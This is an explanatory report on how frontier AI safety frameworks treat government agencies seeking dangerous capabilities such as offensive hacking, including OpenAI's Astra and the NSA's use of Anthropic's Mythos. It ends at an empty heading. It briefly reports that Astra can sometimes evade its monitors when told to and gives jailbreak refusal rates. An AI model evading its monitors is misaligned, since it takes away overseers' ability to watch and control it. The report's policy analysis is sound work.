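# When national-security agencies want the AI capabilities that safety frameworks call dangerous

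## What do safety frameworks count as dangerous, and what do security agencies want?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the capabilities that could make its models severely harmful and says what it will do when a model has them. The best known are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. These companies also have government customers, and military and intelligence agencies have long employed people with several of the capabilities that the frameworks list as dangerous. For example, a foreign-intelligence service could use a model that can break into well-defended computers, though the same model would be dangerous if a criminal gang had it.

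Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks. Most risk management of this kind is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

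A usage policy, unlike a safety framework, sets out what customers may do with a developer's models, and it covers uses that are far from catastrophic. OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its usage policy also forbids customers to use its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, which the framework doesn't cover. A customer can therefore break a usage policy with a model that no framework would classify as dangerous. A model can also reach a framework's danger threshold before any customer has used it.

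### How the if-then rule works

The core promise in most frameworks is that the developer will apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of the model: training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering those requests, monitoring and vetting users, and protecting the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't filter requests or monitor use.

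OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole sequence in four weeks in the summer of 2026. The threshold involved is "Critical", OpenAI's highest level. A model reaches it if it can find zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in many well-protected systems and write working code to exploit them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

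OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model has to write exploits for known flaws. A perfect score on published flaws can mean that the model saw the answers in training, so OpenAI then assembled 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor on these, and during the test it found two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) and used them in an attack. In tests led by human experts, it built an attack on a hardened browser. Once the browser opened a single file, the attack ran commands on the underlying computer.

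OpenAI then compared Astra with the Critical threshold. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it could not rule out that the model met the threshold. That was enough to trigger the first precautions, and by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet it. Companies had acted on such doubt before. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons.

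To safeguard Astra, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet its new security controls, monitored the model's reasoning and actions, and trained it to refuse more reliably. In OpenAI's cyber tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's refusals. Its predecessor refused 59%. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, so the other safeguards matter a good deal. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, concedes that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when testers instruct it to.

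OpenAI initially opened Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This approach, known as trusted access, gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. Astra's published benchmark results are for the model with Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. Under OpenAI's framework, testers likewise use a version that almost never refuses, to find out the most an attacker could get out of the model. A threshold test therefore measures something close to what a trusted user receives.

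Developers can revise what they have promised to do when a model reaches a dangerous capability level. OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, which it left to be written later. When Astra came close to that level, OpenAI paused some of the work, began rewriting the framework, and itself judged the new protections sufficient. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable ones, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic's first policy included a commitment to pause if adequate protections were not ready, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated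 its own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever other companies do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. The goals in its own safety roadmap are also public targets rather than hard commitments.

### The capabilities on the list

METR found three kinds of capability in most of the frameworks. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The second is offensive cyber operations, meaning breaking into, spying on, disrupting or damaging someone else's computer systems. The third is automated AI research, because a model that does the work of a laboratory's researchers could bring on the other dangers before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost,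 or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause.

Developers disagree about whether safety frameworks should cover manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a Google DeepMind threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework because it judged that the risk did not fit its criteria for severe harm, leaving the matter to its usage rules and misuse investigations. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with that code and with Californian law.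 Whether persuasion counts as a "framework" danger therefore depends on the company and on which of its documents one reads.

Most of the weapons and cyber thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's or group's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. Developers measure uplift against different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI measures how much more a model helps novices than the tools available in 2021 did. Amazon compares its models with other public research and tools, such as internet search. Uplift also depends on who uses the model, so a statement of uplift is incomplete unless it names the user. A model that explains routine laboratory steps may greatly improve a student's chances without helping a professional weapons team.

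### The overlap with government work

Each threshold in the table describes an ability that some part of a government already uses, or would use if it could.

| Capability | Threshold, in brief | Government work that needs the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help (OpenAI) | Intrusion for foreign intelligence: entering another state's networks to copy messages and files |
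| Chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons (Anthropic) | Weapons and biodefence research: working out what an enemy could make, and how to detect, treat or counter it |
| Manipulation | Can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (Flynn and colleagues) | Influence operations abroad: shifting what a foreign public or its leaders believe and do |

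Agencies' wants and the frameworks' thresholds match most closely in the cyber row. An agency that collects intelligence from foreign computers wants almost exactly the capability that OpenAI's threshold describes. The US National Security Agency now uses Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic restricted because of its skill at hacking.

The match is looser in the weapons row. Government laboratories already employ experts, so they gain little from a model that brings a beginner up to a basic level. Their needs are closer to Anthropic's higher threshold, which covers a model that could replace one of the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Treaties also shape the demand. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop biological weapons but allows protective research, which requires much of the same knowledge. Nuclear weapons are different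 because the United States and several other countries openly design and maintain them as a matter of policy. OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study the nuclear risk outside a classified setting, so governments must judge the danger and are also possible users of the capability.

Influence operations require the same ability to persuade whether they aim to spread a lie or rebut one. If an agency asked for this ability from a developer whose framework has no threshold for manipulation, only the developer's usage policy would restrict it.

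Software flaws show most clearly why one ability serves both attack and defence. Suppose a browser mishandles a certain kind of file, so that a carefully built file can make it run a stranger's commands. A defender and an attacker both have to notice the mistake in the code, work out which input triggers it, and confirm that the result is serious, most surely by building a working exploit. Their work is identical up to that point. The defender then reports the flaw to the browser's maintainers, who write a fix for users to install, while the attacker tells nobody and sends the file to a victim. When Astra found its two zero-days, it produced everything an attacker would have needed, and OpenAI began disclosing the flaws to the maintainers.

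A filter that checks only the request has little basis for telling attackers from defenders, because both can ask for help finding a flaw in a piece of code and proving that it matters. Strict limits therefore hinder defenders too. OpenAI has acknowledged that its restrictions on Astra will stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses on their own weak points, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Later steps in an attack, such as hiding inside a network for months or copying out its files, have few defensive uses outside authorised exercises, so a developer can refuse to help with them while hindering defenders less.

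An intelligence agency that finds a security flaw has reasons both to report it and to keep it secret. Reporting the flaw protects the agency's own country's computers but gives up a way into foreign ones, while keeping it secret leaves both exposed. The US government has a standing procedure for making this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A model that finds flaws faster gives the agency more of these choices, but it doesn't determine which flaws the agency reports.

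### Three separate questions

Arguments over these sales tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Whether a capability is dangerous depends on the model, and developers assess it with benchmarks, expert tests and uplift studies. Astra is equally able to break into a browser whoever signs the contract. The expected harm does vary with the user, and how much weight to give that is disputed.

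Whether an agency is entitled to use a capability is a legal question that depends on its mandate, the courts or legislators who supervise it, its contract and the developer's usage policy. An agency may have clear authority to enter a foreign ministry's network but none to enter a citizen's phone. Benchmark scores are not evidence of that authority, and a lawful mandate does not make the model less capable.

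*Do the safeguards still work for this user?* Trusted access makes this question the easiest of the three to overlook, because it is a safeguard that works partly by lifting other safeguards. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among its protections because it expects that the people admitted will not use the model to cause severe harm. Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse include exemptions from its filters for trusted users. An agency that wants to break into computers needs refusals and filters removed or loosened, because they would block that work. Monitoring may also be lost if the agency runs the model on a closed network or will not let a company see its targets. Protection then depends on the agency's own security and discipline, and anyone who steals its access gets a model that seldom refuses. Vetting users also addresses only one of the two dangers for which OpenAI prepared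 Astra. The other was that the model itself would take harmful actions nobody had authorised, which can happen even when the user is honest and has full legal authority.

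## Do the frameworks say who may hold a dangerous capability?

The frameworks rarely say who may hold a dangerous capability. Most capability thresholds describe how much a model could help a hypothetical attacker, such as a science graduate who wants to make a biological weapon, and developers test for this before they have any customers for the model. The rules on safeguards do cover actual users, and they allow both Anthropic and OpenAI to relax restrictions for people they trust. Neither company's framework explains how this works when the trusted user is a government that wants the dangerous capability for its own operations.

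### Anthropic's current policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns of one table. The strongest clause on states is in the industry column, so it doesn't bind Anthropic.

Two of Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns a hypothetical programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. A model reaches this threshold if the programme could use it in place of that specialist at every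 stage from designing a new agent to spreading it. Only weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 count.

A government laboratory could easily fit that description of a rich and expert team. Anthropic says it means teams "that would be realistic for real-world threat actors", but it doesn't define a threat actor. The term usually covers a hostile state's weapons programme but not an allied biodefence laboratory. The test result would be the same for both, since a model that can replace the specialist on one team can do so on the other.

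At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain safeguards it calls ASL-3 protections. They include classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen requests and answers, and access controls that exempt trusted users from that screening. At the higher threshold, the company will apply protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses. The policy doesn't define a trusted user or limit the work an exemption can cover. A national-security agency could qualify, though the policy doesn't mention agencies.

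The industry column covers more powerful users as the danger grows. At the lower weapons threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. At the threshold for automated research, the argument should cover every user and team, "including those backed by top-tier states". This threshold concerns fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples include weapons development, but for now the company tests only for automated AI research, which it finds easier to assess. A model could therefore become able to do the work of a large weapons laboratory without any test in the policy detecting it.

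Read literally, the phrase about top-tier states includes the US armed forces as well as China's. Anthropic makes no exception for its home government or for allies. But the clause covers only catastrophic harm, which Anthropic understands as existential threats or a "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Ordinary espionage falls far short of that, so a developer could supply an intelligence agency with a hacking model and still argue that it had followed the recommendation. That argument would be harder to make about supplying a weapons laboratory that wanted a decisive lead over its rivals, because Anthropic wrote this threshold partly to address sudden shifts in the balance of power.

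Government use comes up directly in only one of the thresholds, where the danger comes from the model itself. Anthropic is concerned about AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets and that could carry out sabotage. It expects the problem first inside AI companies and later, perhaps, in systems "deployed within government". Whether a system meets this threshold depends on reliance and access as well as ability, so the same model might fall below it when used by a student and above it when used by a defence ministry. This is the clearest case in Anthropic's policy of a threshold that depends on who holds the model, and here government use is a reason for more caution.

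States otherwise appear as attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a February 2026 goal to build an in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty combined. One purpose was to stay ahead of state-sponsored groups with large teams trying to defeat the filters. Anthropic met the goal on 6 October. It has not published a similar goal for checking what a state does with a model after Anthropic has switched off the filters for that state.

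The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who implements the policy, must review major contracts for consistency with it. A large sale to a defence department would presumably count as a major contract, but the policy contains little that the officer could check it against beyond the general duty to maintain the safeguards.

### What Anthropic required before the rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic defined its higher weapons threshold, CBRN-4, by a model's ability to help a state weapons programme. Under version 2.2 of its framework, in force from May 2025, a model met the threshold if it could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs" that already had expert teams, for example by designing new weapons or greatly accelerating existing work. The definition neither exempted friendly states nor forbade sales to them. A model with this ability would meet CBRN-4 even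 if no state had ever asked for it, and would then require stronger safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet specified. CBRN-4 also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, whereas the 2026 thresholds name only chemical and biological ones.

For models that could help beginners make weapons, Anthropic aimed to protect the weights from theft by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It did not aim to protect them from stronger states with programmes that specifically target the company, because it expected tests to confirm that such a model would not meaningfully increase the harm those states could do. This reasoning doesn't apply to models that help experts, and for those Anthropic expected to need security against states as well.

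Version 2.2 also had a more exact rule on trusted users than its successor. Before sharing a model with reduced safeguards, Anthropic had to set criteria for when that was appropriate and then demonstrate that other controls would give "equivalent levels of assurance". The suggested controls were vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging and incident planning. If a government laboratory had wanted the biology filters off, Anthropic could have agreed if, for example, close monitoring of a few named scientists gave it as much confidence as the filters had. If the laboratory had refused to share its logs, Anthropic would have had to leave the filters on or find equivalent assurance elsewhere, and the laboratory's good reputation would not have been enough.

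Anthropic (2026) still has a non-binding outline from October 2024 on its policy page, in which it proposed to vet partners on two criteria, their overall trustworthiness and "the beneficial nature of their use-case". Its example of a partner who might need looser safeguards was someone doing safety testing, which few people would dispute is beneficial. An agency that breaks into foreign networks is a harder case, because the intrusion may benefit one country at another's expense, and the outline doesn't specify whose benefit counts.

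Another clause in version 2.2 affected government customers without naming them. It required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the deployment and security criteria even in a partner's own computing environment, where the safeguards might differ. A classified government network run by a contractor would be such an environment, so Anthropic would still have had to show that the protections worked after moving a model there.

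Version 3.4 contains neither the requirement of equivalent assurance nor the clause on partners' environments. Both may survive in practice, since Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it built under the older rules. The company explains that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, and that it now prefers to focus on the argument a developer should be able to make. That is a fair complaint about lists, but the equivalence rule was a general standard that an outsider could have applied to a government contract. The current text has no standard as clear for trusted users.

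### How cyber operations left the policy

Version 2.2 listed hacking in a separate table as a capability under assessment, not as a full threshold. Anthropic defined it as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. The definition did not specify an attacker. Anthropic held off on setting a threshold partly because defenders might use the same ability enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary. In the meantime, it would consult experts, test its models and consider tiered access to any models with advanced cyber skills.

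Anthropic removed the entry in version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 has no cyber threshold, and the changelog lists no such removal in the four updates since 3.0. Anthropic still treats hacking as a danger. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to meet Californian law, covers cyber offence, and the policy leaves such legal duties to documents of that kind.

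The move still has a practical effect. When Anthropic restricted Mythos that spring, the Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold for the model to cross, and the officer who reviews contracts for consistency with that policy has none to apply. An agency's request for a hacking model is therefore governed by the compliance framework, the usage policy and whatever the two sides negotiate.

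### OpenAI's thresholds and its idea of trust

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, has two levels for each danger, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant background) meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of engineering a biological threat with laboratory tools and no human help.

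In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep cyber operations small. It might do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them. The definitions of High and Critical, the level that Astra met, don't specify who does the hacking, so a model used only by the US government could meet both.

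OpenAI mentions the attackers in the next column of the table, where it describes the severe harm it fears at each level. For High in biology and chemistry, it fears more frequent terrorism by "non-state actors". For Critical in cyber, it fears catastrophe from "unilateral actors" and from the hacking of military or industrial systems. OpenAI doesn't define "unilateral actors". The term surely covers a lone criminal, and it might also cover a state that acts without its allies.

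The attacker's identity also matters earlier, when OpenAI decides which capabilities to track. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it with older tools at that scale, at that cost or through "that threat actor". Hacking by a large intelligence service would fail this test if only the actor counted, since such services already break into well-protected systems. It could still pass on scale or cost, because a model might let the same service attack a thousand targets instead of ten. OpenAI doesn't require the harm to be new in all three respects, so harm caused by an experienced government user isn't automatically excluded.

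In one case, the wording does seem to set open government work apart. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a research category, with no High or Critical level, and describes the nuclear part as help towards a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". That description fits a secret programme much better than a laboratory whose government openly maintains an arsenal.

OpenAI can take users' trustworthiness into account after a model has reached a threshold, when it writes a Safeguards Report. The report identifies the ways severe harm could happen in a given deployment, matches each with safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. For harm by malicious users, the company can argue that the model reliably refuses or that monitors will catch abuse in time. It can also argue for trust-based access, the claim that the people admitted "are not going to use it in a way" that creates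 the severe harm in question.

This makes the user's identity important, but only as evidence for a prediction. OpenAI must still specify how well each safeguard has to work and how it would measure that. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the decision.

OpenAI's rules apply to any external deployment, with no exemption for governments. A special version for an agency might even need a new review, because the framework covers any significant change in deployment conditions that makes an earlier Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applicable. The examples include fine-tuning and releasing weights, but not turning off refusals for one customer. Turning off refusals would still fit the rule well, because it would undermine any earlier report that relied on them.

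OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 repeats much of the High cyber definition in its second tier but adds that the model must provide substantial uplift to "small organizations". The third cyber tier, like Critical, doesn't specify an actor. A national intelligence agency isn't a small organisation, so a model that helped only such agencies could stay below the second tier until it reached the third. The biological tiers still refer to novices and experts.

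The document's general description of cyber risk is broader. It covers either lowering the barriers for malicious actors or raising the impact that anyone can achieve in "offensive cyber operations". The second part doesn't depend on malice, so it could include a military hacking unit. OpenAI says in the same document that it tailors safeguards to a model's capability and deployment. The document mentions governments as regulators and sources of expert advice, but not as users, and it doesn't discuss trusted access.

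### Has OpenAI replaced its framework?

No replacement was publicly known by early December 2026. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. Constantin reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the growing risks to Astra and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing Critical threshold.

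Later OpenAI documents cover how the company trains and releases its models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes that developers produce structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before continuing the most advanced training runs. OpenAI was then working on a framework to codify that practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and describes how the company contains models during research, watches them in internal use and protects against misuse after release. Until a new edition appears, the April 2025 wording is the best guide to what OpenAI means by trust-based access.

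### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, cautions that each developer's policy is distinct despite the shared parts, and the policies do differ in the attackers they describe. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework set its CBRN threshold at uplift to actors with low to medium resources, but its cyber threshold covered uplift in high-impact attacks by anyone. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) was similar. It specified people of low and moderate skill for known chemical and biological weapons, but described its main cyber dangers by their results, such as the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network.

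Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) was more specific about hackers. Its cyber threshold was help that would let a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of the field, discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Professional hacking units are far more skilled than that. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which shares its title with OpenAI's document, defined the dangers by purpose, as significant uplift to an actor *seeking* to build or use a weapon of mass destruction or to carry out highly destructive cyberattacks. Governments can have these purposes as readily as criminals.

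xAI took another route in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). For malicious use, it measured how often its model answered requests that it was supposed to refuse, and set the limit at one in twenty. That is a test of the safeguards, so it needs no attacker. The same document has the most direct statement on government access among these developers. xAI wrote that it might offer a future model's full functions only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. It set no conditions on what the agencies could do with them.

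| Developer and edition | Attacker in the chemical or biological threshold | Attacker in the cyber threshold | Rule on trusted or government users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic training; at the higher level, a well-resourced team | No cyber threshold | Trusted users may get filter exemptions; no rule for governments |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with basic training; at the higher level, a moderately resourced state programme | No threshold; capability under assessment | Looser safeguards for trusted users if other controls gave equivalent assurance |
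| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices at High; at Critical, an expert or the model alone | None named | Trust-based access can count as a safeguard; no rule for governments |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Novices in tier 2; in tier 3, an expert or the model alone | Small organisations in tier 2; none in tier 3 | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | None named | No rule for governments |
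| Meta, 2025 | People of low and moderate skill | None named in the main thresholds | No rule for governments |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Anyone seeking to build or use such a weapon | Anyone seeking to carry out highly destructive attacks | No rule for governments |
| Amazon, 2025 | A non-expert | A moderately skilled person | No rule for governments |
| xAI, 2025 | None; counts answers to prohibited requests | None; counts answers to prohibited requests | Full functions may go only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies |

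Developers specify the attacker more often for biological weapons than for hacking. One likely reason is that very few people can make a biological weapon today, and a model might greatly increase their number, so it makes sense to define the danger by the least skilled person who could succeed. Hacking is already common, so a model contributes more by adding speed and scale, which matter whoever the user is. The thresholds are therefore least specific about the user for hacking, the capability agencies want most.

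### When the government is the user

The thresholds describe an attacker in order to measure what a model can do. If OpenAI finds that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, the model has reached High, even if OpenAI sells it only to professors. The customer matters when the company chooses safeguards, because professors may need less supervision than the public. An agency can therefore use these texts to argue that it needs fewer restrictions, but not that a model is safe because the agency is reputable.

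A military cyber command might want a model at OpenAI's Critical level, without refusals, to disable an enemy's air-defence computers. To use the second argument, OpenAI would have to claim that the command won't use the model in a way that creates the severe harm OpenAI fears. Yet the command openly intends to hack military systems, which OpenAI lists among its fears. OpenAI could reply that a lawful command under civilian orders is not a "unilateral actor", or that the operation would fall below its high bar for severe harm. Both replies are reasonable, but the framework doesn't endorse either, and the second would become weaker if the command meant to use the model in a major war.

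A biodefence laboratory has an easier case for access at the High level than at Critical. OpenAI's fear at High is terrorism by people outside any government, and a vetted state laboratory is about as far from that description as a user can be. At Critical, OpenAI fears that the ability to create a new and deadly agent will spread at all. A state laboratory that gained this ability would be another place from which such an agent could escape or be stolen, even if all its scientists were honest.

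Developers can defend leaving this question out. They wrote the frameworks mainly with public products and stolen weights in mind, and a government customer has a contract, a legal mandate and named officials whom a company can question. A published list of acceptable governments would also be awkward to maintain as governments change, and would insult those left off it. But a framework can guide such decisions without a list. Anthropic's old rule on equivalent assurance did so in one sentence, and it would have applied to both a friendly agency and a private laboratory.

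Without such a rule, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to report. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover every publicly deployed model and certain models it uses internally. The report would not have to cover a model supplied only to an agency and not used by Anthropic's own staff, though the company may include it voluntarily. Anthropic may also redact details to comply with national-security restrictions or contracts, but it must disclose that each redaction exists.

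## How did the NSA come to use Anthropic's restricted hacking model?

Claude Mythos is a line of Anthropic models that are unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. Within two weeks, reporters had learned that these included the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold at the time and no rule for government customers, so the company and the government worked out the terms between themselves. Most of what the public knows about those terms comes from anonymous officials.

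### What Mythos Preview could do

In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. Mythos Preview also built 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, while an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, built two in several hundred attempts. *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's results, reports these figures and adds that people without security expertise could ask the model to look for flaws overnight. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model.

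The British government's AI Security Institute reported its own tests of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which an attacker must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, taking over the whole network in three of ten attempts. But the test could not show whether the model would get past people watching for it, because the network had no security staff or monitoring (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*). In May, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities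 advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

One of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding Mythos Preview from general release was its skill at building attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about two steps that come after finding a flaw. The model could turn a flaw into an "exploit primitive", a limited but reliable capability such as overwriting a chosen piece of memory, and then combine several primitives into a complete attack. Modern browsers and operating systems have layers of protection, so a single flaw seldom gives an attacker control, and few people have the skill to chain several together.

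Anthropic released the model through Project Glasswing, a programme that let organisations use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. The programme offered $100 million in usage credits, according to *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the capabilities that make such models dangerous "in the wrong hands" also make them invaluable for repairing important software. Anthropic therefore described the danger from the start as depending partly on who had the model.

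### From the April launch to a classified contract

Anthropic had considered supporting government hacking well before it announced Mythos. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic plans national security expansion* (October 2025) reported that the company planned to let customers such as the Defense Department use its Claude Gov models to conduct cyber operations, with a human in the loop. Anthropic makes these models only for national-security customers, who at that time used Claude for tasks such as analysing cyber threats. The report relied on one anonymous source, and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

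On 16 April 2026, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* described talks between the White House and Anthropic about using Mythos Preview across the federal government. A few days later, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cited two anonymous sources who said the NSA already had the model. Anthropic had given about 40 organisations access but named only 12, and one source said the NSA was among the unnamed ones. The reported access was awkward for the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA and had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over limits on military use. Neither source explained what the NSA was doing with the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, but the NSA's British counterparts had said publicly that they had access through the AI Security Institute.

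Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend power grids, hospitals and other civilian systems, did not have Mythos. This is weak evidence that the government wanted the model mainly for attack. CISA should have been among the first to get it if defensive need alone had decided access, but Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model, and the administration had spent a year cutting the agency's capacity, which may have slowed its response.

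Later that month, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more companies. Officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. They also feared misuse. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* interpreted the opposition as an apparent attempt to monopolise the model through the NSA. That seems too strong, since Anthropic expanded Glasswing to roughly 150 organisations by June, after weeks of work with the government.

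By then the NSA was reportedly using the model to search for flaws in Microsoft products and other widely used software, which AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026) also records. Finding these flaws could help the agency either secure US government systems or spy on foreign ones, because US government offices and many of the NSA's foreign targets use Microsoft software.

In May, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, announced a joint task force on frontier models. Politico learned of it from a leaked email and two anonymous sources, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Plans to Adopt and Weaponize Latest Cyber-Capable AI Models*. The task force was to study how the Pentagon could safely use leading models in all its missions, including on networks that hold some of the intelligence agencies' most sensitive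 secrets. Politico thought the task force would probably explore Mythos. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico that AI was becoming essential to both defensive and offensive operations.

By 23 May, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model while the two sides finalised a classified agreement, according to unnamed officials cited in *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. One reason was that the agencies' classified data centres lacked the latest Nvidia chips, which the newest versions of ChatGPT needed, whereas Mythos could also run on the previous generation. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not cover the NSA.

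The officials also described two of the contract's terms. It would keep the model away from Americans' data, and it would omit the phrase "any lawful use", which the Pentagon had demanded and Anthropic had resisted. The NSA could easily accept this because the law already bars it from gathering intelligence inside the United States and restricts what it may collect on Americans abroad. Anthropic's main demands in the Pentagon dispute had been no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. Helping the NSA break into a foreign ministry's computers would violate neither demand.

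### Anthropic's engineers at the NSA

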